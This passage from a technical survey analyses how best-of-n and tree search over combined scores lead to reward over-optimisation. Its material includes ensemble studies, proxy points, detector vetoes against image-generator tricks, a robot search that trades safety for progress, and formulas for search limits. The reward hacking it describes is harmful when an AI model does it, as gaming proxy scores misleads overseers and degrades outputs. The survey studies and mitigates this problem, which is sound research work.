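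A search doesn't change the language model, but it can select outputs that show the same habits. If the model writes lists 8% of the time, a pool of 32 answers has a 93% chance of containing at least one list. A search whose scores are all higher for lists will then usually have one to pick.

### Why the two studies differ in emphasis

Two studies of ensembles have results that conflict less than their conclusions do. Coste and colleagues conclude that conservative ensembles practically eliminate over-optimisation in best-of-n, while Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

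The studies differ mainly in the source of the errors. In the first, another reward model supplied the labels and the noise was random, so there was little consistent human bias for every member to learn. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data, in which the preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones. Every member learned to favour length slightly, and training exaggerated this tendency.

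The two studies also differed in how far they optimised and how they measured failure. Coste and colleagues searched over 12,500 samples, while Eisenstein and colleagues used at most 64, and tracked a single gold score. Eisenstein and colleagues found most of their failures in training, which moved the model much further than best-of-64 did, and they read the outputs for specific habits. A gold model with the same bias as the proxies would have missed those habits. Evaluation with PaLM 2, which had not been trained on the preference data, revealed more reward hacking in training than evaluation with the larger reward model did.

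The two papers' results support using ensembles in a search to reduce errors that the members don't share, but give no reason to expect ensembles to catch a bias in the preference data. Both papers used models that are small and old by current standards. Later research has mostly reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), some groups use one network with several scoring heads, others give each member a small set of its own trainable weights, and others average the members' weights into one model. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that work of this kind varies only the final training, so the members still share their pretraining.

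*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead trains a single reward model against the search. The program samples several answers and selects among them using the reward model's scores. Training then lowers the scores of the selected answers while still fitting the model to human preference data. In principle this could remove a bias towards lists that the preference data didn't support, but it couldn't remove a bias that is present in the human choices.

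When a search combines different kinds of score, the designer can choose scores with different origins. The results of running code against tests and a reward model's score probably share fewer errors than a log-likelihood and a self-evaluation from the same language model. The example of Eisenstein and colleagues also suggests checking the search by rescoring the winning outputs with a separately pretrained model. If the new scores are much less favourable, the search has probably followed the original scorer's errors.

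### Qualities that no score measures

Even perfectly accurate scores can lead a search to bad outputs if they omit something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this with a simple model. The world has L attributes that a person values, the proxy includes fewer than L of them, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. If optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible value, because lowering an omitted attribute frees resources to raise one that the proxy includes.

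Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, but the proxy covers only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. With invented starting values, and with zero as the lowest possible value, optimisation might go like this:

| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
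|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Raising the proxy improves the system at first because revenue and engagement start out low. After the second row, true utility falls while the proxy keeps rising, and the system ends up worse than it began. The scores contain no error here. Rescaling revenue and engagement could change the balance between them but couldn't protect diversity or well-being.

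The main theorem gives conditions under which this must happen for any incomplete proxy. Roughly, states of the world that are too extreme in any direction must be impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute the proxy leaves out must be able to fall far enough to outweigh the gains. These conditions typically hold when each further increase in an attribute adds less value and takes more resources.

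A search over finished answers picks from what the language model wrote and doesn't reallocate resources like this, so a quality can fall only as far as it does in the candidates. But answers also have limited length and attention, and space used for whatever the scores reward isn't available for anything else. If an unmeasured quality has a correlation of −0.3 with the combined score and both are normal, the best of 100 candidates is on average 0.75 standard deviations below the mean on that quality, and the best of 10,000 is 1.16 below. With a correlation of zero, the search does the quality no harm on average.

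One of two remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to hold constant every attribute that the proxy leaves out, so that a gain in the proxy is a real gain. They admit that this is hard when the list of those attributes is long and unknown. A search can do a rough version of this by rejecting candidates that look unusual in ways the scores ignore, such as length or format.

The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy so that, at each stage, it covers the attributes where a small change matters most relative to the resources it uses. In the example, revenue and engagement qualify at the start, all four attributes are equal in the second row, and after that the proxy should switch to diversity and well-being. The guarantee holds only for small steps by an optimiser that doesn't waste resources. In practice, somebody has to read the winning outputs regularly and add a score for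 anything that starts to go missing.

### Proxy points

Raising a proxy's score can also help up to a certain value and do harm beyond it. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, call that value the proxy point. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward, METEOR, measured how closely the reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. Their gold reward averaged other automatic measures of text quality and diversity and did not use human judgement.

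When training used either reward alone, the gold reward first rose and then fell. A surface fitted to the gold reward as a function of both rewards peaked at a different place from the two proxy points found separately. The paper attributes this difference to the correlation between the rewards. Limits found for each score in isolation can therefore be wrong for a combination.

Their best method kept the model as close as possible to the original while steering each reward to its joint proxy point. During training, it gave a reward a positive weight when it was below its target and a negative weight when it was above. This beat training on a sum with fixed weights, even though both approaches had ten preliminary runs for tuning. Setting the targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results, as did using the proxy points found for each reward separately.

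Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that every version of their method needs some access to the gold reward, and that they tested only two rewards on one task. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplements the method for comparison with one learned reward model, repeats the search for the proxy point several times and uses the most cautious value. The original method also had no guarantee that its final model, rather than the average over training, would settle at the targets. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this for constraints that set a minimum for each reward.

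The simplest equivalent in a search is to stop rewarding each score at its own limit θ_i:

S = Σ w_i · min(z_i, θ_i)

This is clipping with a limit based on gold reward instead of the shape of the distribution. In the Student-t example, the limit on the total would be about 3, where expected quality peaks. If quality falls beyond the limit, as it does there, the program can also subtract points for exceeding it. The values from a training run don't carry over to a search, because they describe the average output of a changing model, while a search needs a limit for individual candidates.

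### Safety scores in a robot search

Even if a missing quality has a score, the designer still has to decide how to combine it with the others. In November 2026, Khattar, Liu and colleagues studied this with a simulated robot arm in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. A model turns camera images and an instruction into N possible movements. A verifier simulates each one for five control steps and rates it for safety, from −1 to 0, and for progress on the task, from −1 to 1. The robot carries out the movement with the highest sum of the two scores, weighted equally.

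Although the scores have similar ranges, combining them creates a questionable trade-off. In the paper's formula, one predicted safety violation lowers the total by 0.1, while newly grasping the object raises it by up to 0.2. A movement that grasps the object unsafely can therefore score higher than a safe one that makes no progress.

Khattar and colleagues put controlled errors into the verifier. One version misjudged object positions by about 10 centimetres, and the other two made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. Over 60 tasks with ten attempts each, they compared N = 1 with N = 75:

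| Verifier | Tasks completed safely | Attempts with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None (N = 1) | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Perfect, N = 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| With errors, N = 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |

On average, searching with a faulty verifier still helped a little, but it lost most of the safety benefit. In some groups of tasks, a wider search made results worse. On the hardest tasks near human hands, with the over-responsive arm, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues chose these groups after seeing the results, so these examples are only illustrative, although the pattern in this group persisted when they added more attempts.

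The program can put safety first by discarding every movement with a predicted violation, then picking the remaining movement with the most task progress. This filter resembles the threshold rule in GDPO. It prevents the program from accepting a predicted violation in exchange for more progress, but it can't reject a movement that the verifier wrongly predicts to be safe. When Khattar and colleagues applied the filter to saved decisions with position errors, the number of unsafe choices rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75.

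Part of that increase may come from how they counted. They left out decisions in which the filter rejected every candidate. There were 268 of these with 5 candidates, probably among the more dangerous decisions, and none with 75. But under the two arm errors, the number of decisions hardly changed with N, and missed violations still increased, from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42.

Changing the weights gave mixed results. Khattar and colleagues fitted new weights to the accurate simulator's scores. With position errors, the fitted weight on safety was zero, which suggests that the noise had made the safety score useless for choosing movements. Safe completion rose from 45.5% to 47.7%, but violations also rose, from 8.5% to 9.2%. The new weights helped slightly with the over-responsive arm and did harm on both measures with the under-responsive one. (The new weights also changed how sharply the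 program favoured high scores, so this isn't a clean test of the balance between safety and progress.)

Choosing at random among high-scoring movements, with better odds for higher scores, worked somewhat better than always taking the top one. At its best settings, it raised safe completion by about 4 points under both arm errors but only about 1 point with position errors.

### Vetoes

A detector for a known exploit can act as a veto on a combined score instead of as another term in the sum. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) use this design to train image generators in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. Their main reward comes from a model trained on about 5 million human votes. Other rewards check whether the image contains what the prompt requested and, for prompts that call for strict adherence, whether it avoids unrequested additions.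 They z-score each reward before adding them together.

They examined 205 failures of a model trained this way and found two recurring tricks, garbled text that nobody had requested and a drift towards photographic realism in prompts for other styles. They then built a detector for each trick. If a detector flags an image, v is 1, otherwise 0, and the preference reward z becomes

z − v · max(z, 0)

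If the detector flags an image with a preference z-score of 2.3, the score drops to 0, but a flagged image at −0.4 stays at −0.4. An image gets no bonus for passing the detector, so optimisation does not favour passing for its own sake.

The alternative is to add the detector's verdict as another reward. The table shows how often a judge preferred the trained model's images to the original model's, for two different preference rewards:

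| Use of the detectors | Arena reward model | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Added as a reward | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| Veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| No detectors | 64.2% | 58.1% |

The veto clearly beat addition, and a second judge gave the same result. But the veto didn't beat leaving the detectors out. Its benefit was narrower, because a larger share of its wins came from clean text and following the prompt. Averaging the weights of the models trained with and without vetoes gave the best results, 66.0% and 62.6%. Ban and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so small differences mean little.

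These results come from training, where a model can learn to avoid being flagged by a detector. The model doesn't learn during a search, so the advantage over addition may be smaller. The formula also behaves differently in a search. The zero point of the preference score matters, so the program has to subtract the right mean for each prompt, and a flagged candidate can still win on its other scores.

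A search can use a stricter rule and discard every flagged candidate, because it usually has others to choose from. This will remove some good candidates too, but that does little harm if the detector rarely raises false alarms. The exploits that the detector misses are a larger risk. Suppose 1% of outputs contain an exploit that wins whenever it is present, and the detector catches 90% of these outputs. The detector lowers the chance that a pool of 100 contains an uncaught exploit from 63% to 10%, but in a pool of 1,000 the chance is 63% even with the detector.

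## Deciding how far to search

A larger pool gives the search more chances to select an output because of a remaining error in the scores, so a designer also has to decide when to stop searching. Nearly all the theoretical and experimental guidance on this concerns a single proxy.

### Measuring search pressure

For best-of-n, the number of samples determines how far the selected answers move from the model's own:

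KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Let u be an answer's percentile by proxy score among all the answers the model might write, from 0 to 1. Selecting the best of n multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile u by n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers, which equals ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

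The divergence is 0.19 nats at n = 2, 1.84 at n = 16 and 5.91 at n = 1,000. Except when n is small, each doubling of n adds about 0.7 nats. The formula assumes that no two samples tie. If the model writes the same answer every time, the true divergence is zero for any n.

Tree search has no such simple formula, because each selection changes which candidates the program generates next. The optimisation pressure can build up quickly, though. In the special case where a program samples eight candidates at each of ten steps and keeps the best one each time, the divergences add up to 10 × 1.20, or about 12 nats. Best-of-8 on complete solutions generates the same amount of text but reaches only 1.2 nats, and best-of-n would need about 460,000 samples to reach 12 nats.

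### The curve of gold reward

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues measured how gold reward changes with search pressure. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. A 1.2-billion-parameter language model wrote the answers, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of them. The team used 90,000 of these pairs to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

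With d as the square root of the KL divergence, gold reward under best-of-n followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here α describes how fast gold reward rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where its height is α²/(4β). (One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the height, but that is the position of the peak.)

Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, then ran best-of-n with n up to 60,000. The curve predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they already had.

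The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25:

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The peak is broad. Any curve of this form reaches three-quarters of its maximum at half the best value of d. Here, that takes 6 samples, compared with 150 to reach the peak. A designer who doesn't know where the peak is therefore loses little by stopping early, and saves most of the computation.

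Gold reward peaked higher with larger proxies, and α and β changed smoothly with proxy size. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The language model's size had less effect on the stopping point. In a comparison of only two sizes, the 6-billion-parameter model gained less from the search than the smaller one, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

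The curve is an average over many questions, and the curve for a single question can look very different. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, which scored −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which scored 0.55, higher than the sponge.

A limit measured for one search method can't be used for another. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same amount of optimisation or over-optimisation, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare methods. They left beam search for future work. Their gold reward was another reward model, so their results don't account for any difference between that model's scores and what people want.

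### How the limit depends on training data

A proxy trained on more comparisons should support a wider search. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive how much wider. In their model, the gold rewards of possible answers are independent and normal with a spread of σ. For any search with a KL budget of K, using a proxy trained on M comparisons,

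gain in gold reward ≤ σ√(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

K limits the gain even when the proxy is perfect. The gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, by a standard inequality. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). With n = 16 it is 1.92σ, slightly above the 1.77σ that best-of-16 achieves when it selects on gold reward.

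The number of comparisons, M, limits the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. In this model, the data contain no information about any other answer, so the gain can't exceed the gain from picking the best of those 2pM answers, which is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

The resulting rule is to let K grow like ln(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the proxy's information unused, while a larger one risks over-optimisation. Since KL is about ln n − 1 for large n, the rule amounts to n ≈ 2.7pM, so ten times as many comparisons justify ten times as many samples. The limit on the gain grows much more slowly, rising by only about 40% when the number of relevant comparisons goes from 1,000 to a million.

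Nobody can measure p directly, and a tenfold error in p changes the recommended n tenfold. The rule is therefore more useful for adjusting a known limit than for finding one. For example, if 100 samples worked best with a proxy trained on 20,000 comparisons, the rule gives about 200 as the number to try with 40,000 comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and varied M from 600 to 300,000 by including more prompts. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 samples and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

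This peak grew very slowly with M. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √(ln M), the predicted form, explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A linear fit in ln M did almost equally well, at 99.0%, and did slightly better than √(ln M) when random noise changed about a third of the labels (95.4% against 95.1%).

These fits support the claim that extra data bring sharply diminishing returns. They don't test the budget rule, because they relate M to the height of the peak, not to the n at which it occurs. The model's limit also levels off beyond the budget, whereas gold reward can fall there in a real search.

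### Finding the best n from labelled answers

With gold labels, a designer can calculate the best n for a particular proxy. The method of Khalaf and colleagues starts from the average gold reward r(u) of answers at each proxy percentile u. Under best-of-n, expected gold reward is

f(n) = ∫ r(u) · n · u^(n−1) du, with u from 0 to 1

As n grows, the weights n·u^(n−1) move steadily towards higher percentiles. If gold reward rises with the percentile up to some point and then falls, f(n) also rises at first and may later fall, but once it falls it can't rise again.

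Suppose an output whose combined score beats a fraction u of all outputs has true quality r(u) = u − u¹⁰. Quality then peaks at the 77th percentile and drops to zero at the top. If the search picks the highest-scoring of n independent samples, the expected quality is f(n) = n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 10), which is largest at n = √10, or about 3.2. The best whole-number pool size is 3.

The paper's theorem, that f(n) has at most one turning point for any bounded gold reward, is too broad. Adding u¹⁰⁰ to the example gives a counterexample in which gold reward recovers among the top 3% of answers. There, f(n) peaks at n = 4, falls until about n = 26 and then rises well above its first peak. A designer who tested pools of up to 26 would wrongly conclude that further search does harm. Khalaf and colleagues do list a possible shape in which gold reward falls and then rises, so an early decline doesn't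 always justify stopping.

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the turning point in four steps:

1. Collect a set of answers, each with a proxy score and a gold score.
2. Replace the proxy scores with percentiles.
3. Estimate the slope of f(n) from the gold scores.
4. Find the n at which the slope is zero, and round it.

This calibration is needed only once per proxy, so the gold scores can come from a stronger model that would be too expensive to use in every search. But the labelled sample must include enough answers with high proxy scores. The answer chosen by best-of-100 is, on average, at the 99th percentile of proxy scores, and a random sample of 1,000 answers has only about ten above that level.

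Khalaf and colleagues tested HedgeTune on 60,000 answers to a single prompt, using a proxy that matched gold reward except among the top answers, where they reversed the relationship. HedgeTune found the point at which further search began to lower gold reward. In a second test, they trained small proxies on labels from a larger reward model and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Over-optimisation appeared in some runs, and tuning n avoided it there. In other runs, selecting for the proxy lowered gold reward from the start, so the best choice was not to search.

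### Selecting less sharply

A program can also keep a large pool and select from it less aggressively. Soft best-of-n picks candidate i with probability proportional to exp(λr_i), so λ = 0 gives a random choice and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. In the test with a reversed relationship, a tuned λ gave about 10% more gold reward than best-of-n from about 50 samples onwards, even when the proxy was wrong about only the top 5% of answers. Multiplying all the scores by 10 has the same effect as multiplying λ by 10, so λ needs retuning whenever the scale changes.

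Huang, Block and colleagues propose a pessimistic method in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, from 2025. As Khalaf and colleagues note, that paper proves that best-of-n over-optimises when n is large. Its alternative limits the χ² divergence, which averages the squared relative changes in the answers' probabilities. This penalises a huge boost to a few answers much more than KL does. Under such a penalty, the ideal selection multiplies each answer's original probability by

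max(0, (r − λ)/β)

Here β sets the level of caution, and λ is now a cutoff that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The program approximates these probabilities by rejection sampling, accepting each sampled answer with probability proportional to the factor.

Suppose a model writes four answers equally often, with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 5. With β = 3 the cutoff is −1, and the pessimistic method aims to select them 8%, 17%, 25% and 50% of the time. Best-of-16 would return the answer with a score of 5 in 99% of cases. Extra samples bring the pessimistic method closer to its target percentages but don't shift those percentages further towards high scores, so a large pool is no longer a danger in itself. The designer has to choose β instead, and the right value depends on how wrong the proxy is.

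### The largest useful pool at one step

A search that selects partial solutions faces the same problem at every step. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) calculate a limit for a single selection. They assume that one of n candidates is right, that its expected score is higher than each of the others' by a fixed gap, and that every score contains independent normal noise.

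The expected score of the best wrong candidate exceeds that of an average wrong candidate by roughly noise × √(2 ln(n − 1)). The right candidate gets no such boost, because there is only one. Setting the boost equal to the gap and solving for n gives the largest useful pool:

n = 1 + exp(gap² / (2 · noise²))

In their beam search, each of k partial solutions gets k continuations, so the pool has k² candidates and the largest useful beam width is the square root of n, rounded down:

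| Gap divided by noise | Largest pool, formula | Largest pool, exact normal maximum | Beam width, formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | about 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | about 28 | 2 |
| 3 | 91 | about 440 | 9 |

The third column replaces the approximation √(2 ln(n − 1)) with the true expected maximum, which is lower. The formula therefore underestimates the limit by a factor of two to five here. In both columns, a modestly better scorer allows a much larger pool. Tripling the ratio from 1 to 3 raises the formula's limit about 34-fold.

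Selection is still better than chance at the limit. With a ratio of 2 and 28 candidates, it finds the right candidate about half the time, whereas a random pick would find it once in 28 attempts.

More seriously, the decline depends on there being only one right candidate, however large the pool. If each sample instead has a 10% chance of being right and the ratio is 1, the best of 100 is right about half the time, although the formula puts the limit at 2.6. In this case, if the noise is the same for right and wrong candidates, accuracy keeps rising with n, as it does with the normal errors in the winner's curse. Dalal and colleagues present the single right candidate as a worst case, and a designer should use the formula as a worst-case estimate. If a real search gets worse as it widens, the errors probably have some other pattern.

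### Perplexity against a process reward model

Dalal and colleagues compared two scorers on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. One was perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to the language model and is lower for more predictable text. The other was a PRM with 7 billion parameters. Both guided the same beam search, with widths from 1 to 4. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly:

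| Language model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | PRM, width 1 | PRM, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

Widening the search helped all three models with the PRM as scorer, but none of them noticeably with perplexity. At width 4 with perplexity, the standard errors are 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral, large enough that the two declines could partly be chance. The difference between the scorers is more convincing because it appears in all three models.

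The paper describes these results as matching its formula, with a largest useful width of 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the PRM. But it infers both widths from the accuracies and never measures the gap or the noise, so the experiment doesn't test the formula's numerical predictions.

In one biology question, the search rejected a path to the right answer because a path to a wrong one scored 0.009 higher. The top two candidates scored less than 0.1 apart in 44% of 2,770 biology selections. Dalal and colleagues suggest treating such small margins as a warning that a scorer is unsuited to a wide search. Rescaling a combined score changes its margins, so it makes more sense to compare them with the score's spread. A small margin is also harmless when both candidates are right. Dalal and colleagues also suggest a more direct test, which is to compare search widths 1 and 2 on a small set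 of questions with known answers.

Perplexity's failure seems to conflict with the SC-MCTS* experiments on Blocksworld, where the search solved eight more of the 152 problems when log-likelihood was added. Both scores measure the probability the model assigns to its own text. Part of the gain may be chance. If adding log-likelihood solved 14 new problems and lost 6, an exact paired test would give a p-value of 0.12, although eight gains and no losses would give 0.008.

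The task also matters because, as Hao and colleagues argued, likelihood is a better guide to short, fixed-form steps like Blocksworld moves than to free-form reasoning like that needed for Dalal and colleagues' questions. A designer therefore has to measure the useful search width for each task as well as each score.

### How errors build up with depth

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) calls a partial solution viable if some continuation leads to the right answer. If a step-by-step search keeps only one partial solution, it can no longer reach the right answer after any step where a non-viable candidate outscores every viable one.

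The probability that a search stays on a viable path is the product of its chances of surviving each step. If each step has a 5% chance of failure, that probability is 60% after ten steps and 21% after thirty. It keeps falling even if the PRM becomes more accurate with depth, as Joo and Klabjan assume it does, because each new step adds another chance to fail.

Generating more candidates makes it more likely that at least one is viable, but it also adds non-viable ones that may get undeserved high scores. If each continuation has a 10% chance of being viable, four samples include no viable one 66% of the time, while 32 samples include none only 3% of the time. But about 29 of those 32 samples are non-viable. A wider beam helps because a beam of eight loses all its viable candidates only when at least eight non-viable ones outscore them.

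Small errors can also accumulate without any single step failing. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that writes strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, where any string without a *c* is acceptable. A perfect guide would make *a* and *b* equally common. If the guide overrates every partial string ending in *a* by 10%, each letter has a 52.4% chance of being *a*. In 100 letters, the expected excess of 2.4 is half a standard deviation, which is hard to notice. In 10,000 letters, the excess is almost five standard deviations, so the strings are clearly different from those a perfect guide would give.

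All these strings still avoid the letter c, so the example shows a loss of variety, not wrong answers. In a second example, the guide's scores come one step late, so they can't help choose the current step but can show that the previous one was a mistake. This is a reason to let a search go back. VGB, the method Rohatgi and colleagues propose, sometimes erases its latest step, with probabilities that depend on the guide's scores. It beat simpler guided sampling on several measures in tasks such as generating balanced brackets and Python test cases. MCTS can also return to earlier steps, but without the same guarantees.

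### When guided search falls behind plain sampling

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with simply sampling complete solutions. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one final solution is right. One guide was a PRM and the other a value model, which estimates the chance of reaching a right answer from a partial solution. The table shows the search's lead over plain sampling, in percentage points, with a 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems of increasing difficulty:

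| Guide | Final solutions | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model | 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 |
| Value model | 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 |
| PRM | 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 |
| PRM | 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 |

Guidance helped when the search returned one solution, but with 32 solutions it did worse than no guidance at every difficulty level. The value-model search did worse than no guidance from 4 solutions upward on competition problems, and the PRM search did so from 16 upward on school arithmetic. This happened even though the guided search had the advantage of generating eight candidates per step for each solution it kept. The deficit was larger on difficulty levels absent from the training data.

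In 77% to 89% of failed value-model searches, the program generated one or more viable partial solutions at some step but discarded all of them. Generating more candidates while still keeping eight did not help and sometimes reduced coverage.

Coverage matters most when a reliable checker can find the right solution among the 32, as with formal proofs or code tests. If the user needs a single answer and has only a learned score to choose it, plain sampling may not keep its advantage. The results show how much guided search narrows the set of solutions, but they don't show that it gives worse final answers.

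Yu and colleagues also tried choosing candidates at random, favouring high scores, instead of always taking the top scorers. At least one viable candidate survived more often in every setting. On competition problems, the rate rose by 2.8 points at a temperature of 0.1 and by 6.1 points at a temperature of 10. The value model estimates a probability, so at a temperature of 10 even a candidate scored 1 is only about 10% more likely to be chosen than one scored 0. Picking eight of 64 candidates almost at random therefore kept a viable candidate more often than taking the top eight, perhaps because the top eight were often similar and shared the same mistake.

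### Maximin search

Joo and Klabjan address this risk by preferring candidates that differ from each other. Their method, maximin search, keeps the set of m partial solutions with the highest value of

total score − B · √(sum of K_ij over all pairs i, j in the set)

K_ij is the similarity between the PRM's internal representations of solutions i and j. It lies between 0 and 1, and equals 1 when i = j. The program estimates B, the strength of the penalty, from how much the step scores vary within a solution. If the PRM makes similar errors on similar solutions, the penalty equals the largest total error it could make on the set, so the method maximises the worst-case total quality.

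Suppose the search keeps two of three candidates, with scores of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.50, and B = 1. The first two have a similarity of 0.95, so their combined value is 1.78 − √3.9, or −0.19. The first and third have a similarity of 0.1, so their combined value is 1.40 − √2.2, or −0.08. The search keeps the first and third, even though the second scores much higher than the third.

The experiments used a PRM with 1.5 billion parameters and two small language models, with 16 or 64 solutions in parallel. This table gives accuracy on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

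| Language model and test | Solutions | Best-of-n | Beam search with PRM | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 16 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 88.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 64 | 88.4% | 87.5% | 89.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 16 | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 64 | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GSM8K | 16 | 89.3% | 88.9% | 89.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GSM8K | 64 | 89.6% | 91.4% | 91.2% |
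| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 16 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 64 | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

Maximin beat ordinary PRM beam search in seven of these eight comparisons, and by an average of 1.9 points across all eight. Ordinary PRM beam search did worse than best-of-n in five of the eight, so guiding the search at every step was often no better than choosing once at the end.

The paper's headline gain of 17% to 35% is relative, and its printed results don't support it. Averaging the relative gains over all four tests gives between 3% and 28%, depending on the language model and the number of solutions. The largest gains come from two AIME tests with only 30 problems each. On one of them, an increase from 8.9% to 16.7% is a relative gain of 88%, but only about two more problems solved.

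A further test added random noise to the PRM's scores on 100 problems. With a standard deviation of 1, beam search lost 12.7% of its accuracy, compared with 1.4% for maximin. The penalty added about 0.3% to the running time, so maximin is a practical precaution for a beam search with an unreliable scorer. It doesn't protect against an error that affects dissimilar solutions equally, such as a preference for long answers.

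### The limit for a combined score

All the curves and limits above describe one proxy at a time. Khattar and colleagues varied the pool size for a sum of two scores in their robot experiments, but did not rescale the scores. A designer who adds rescaled scores can treat the total as a single proxy and apply the same methods to it.

For a weighted sum, the gap between right and wrong candidates is the weighted sum of the individual gaps. If the errors are independent, the noise is the square root of the sum of the squared, weighted noises. Suppose one score has a gap of 2 and a noise of 1, and another has a gap of 5 and a noise of 5. The formula of Dalal and colleagues then gives:

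| Selection by | Gap divided by noise | Largest pool, formula |
|---|---|---|
| First score | 2.00 | 8.4 |
| Second score | 1.00 | 2.6 |
| Raw sum | 1.37 | 3.6 |
| Equal sum after dividing each score by its noise | 2.12 | 10.5 |
| Best weights after that division (2 to 1) | 2.24 | 13.2 |

Adding the raw scores reduces the useful pool to less than half that of the first score alone, because nearly all the noise comes from the second score. Rescaling the scores makes the combination better than either score alone. When right candidates are rare, z-scoring has almost the same effect as dividing by the noise. But if the two scores' errors correlate at 0.5, the limit for the equal sum falls to 5.5, and the first score alone is again better.

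Cautious ensembles can also raise the search limit, and heavy-tailed errors in the total score can lower it. Changing the weights, caps or regions can alter which candidates score highest, so a limit measured before the change may no longer hold.

A search limit for a combined score is also of little use unless the means and spreads used to standardise the component scores are fixed. HedgeTune assumes that an answer's proxy percentile doesn't depend on the other answers in the pool. If the program computes the means and spreads from the current pool, adding a candidate can reverse the order of two others, so enlarging the pool changes the proxy as well as the search pressure.

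## Testing a combined score before relying on it

A combined score may pick no better answers than a simpler rule, even if its builder chose the scale, weights and search limit carefully. To check this, the builder needs prompts with gold labels that nobody used while designing the score.

### What to compare

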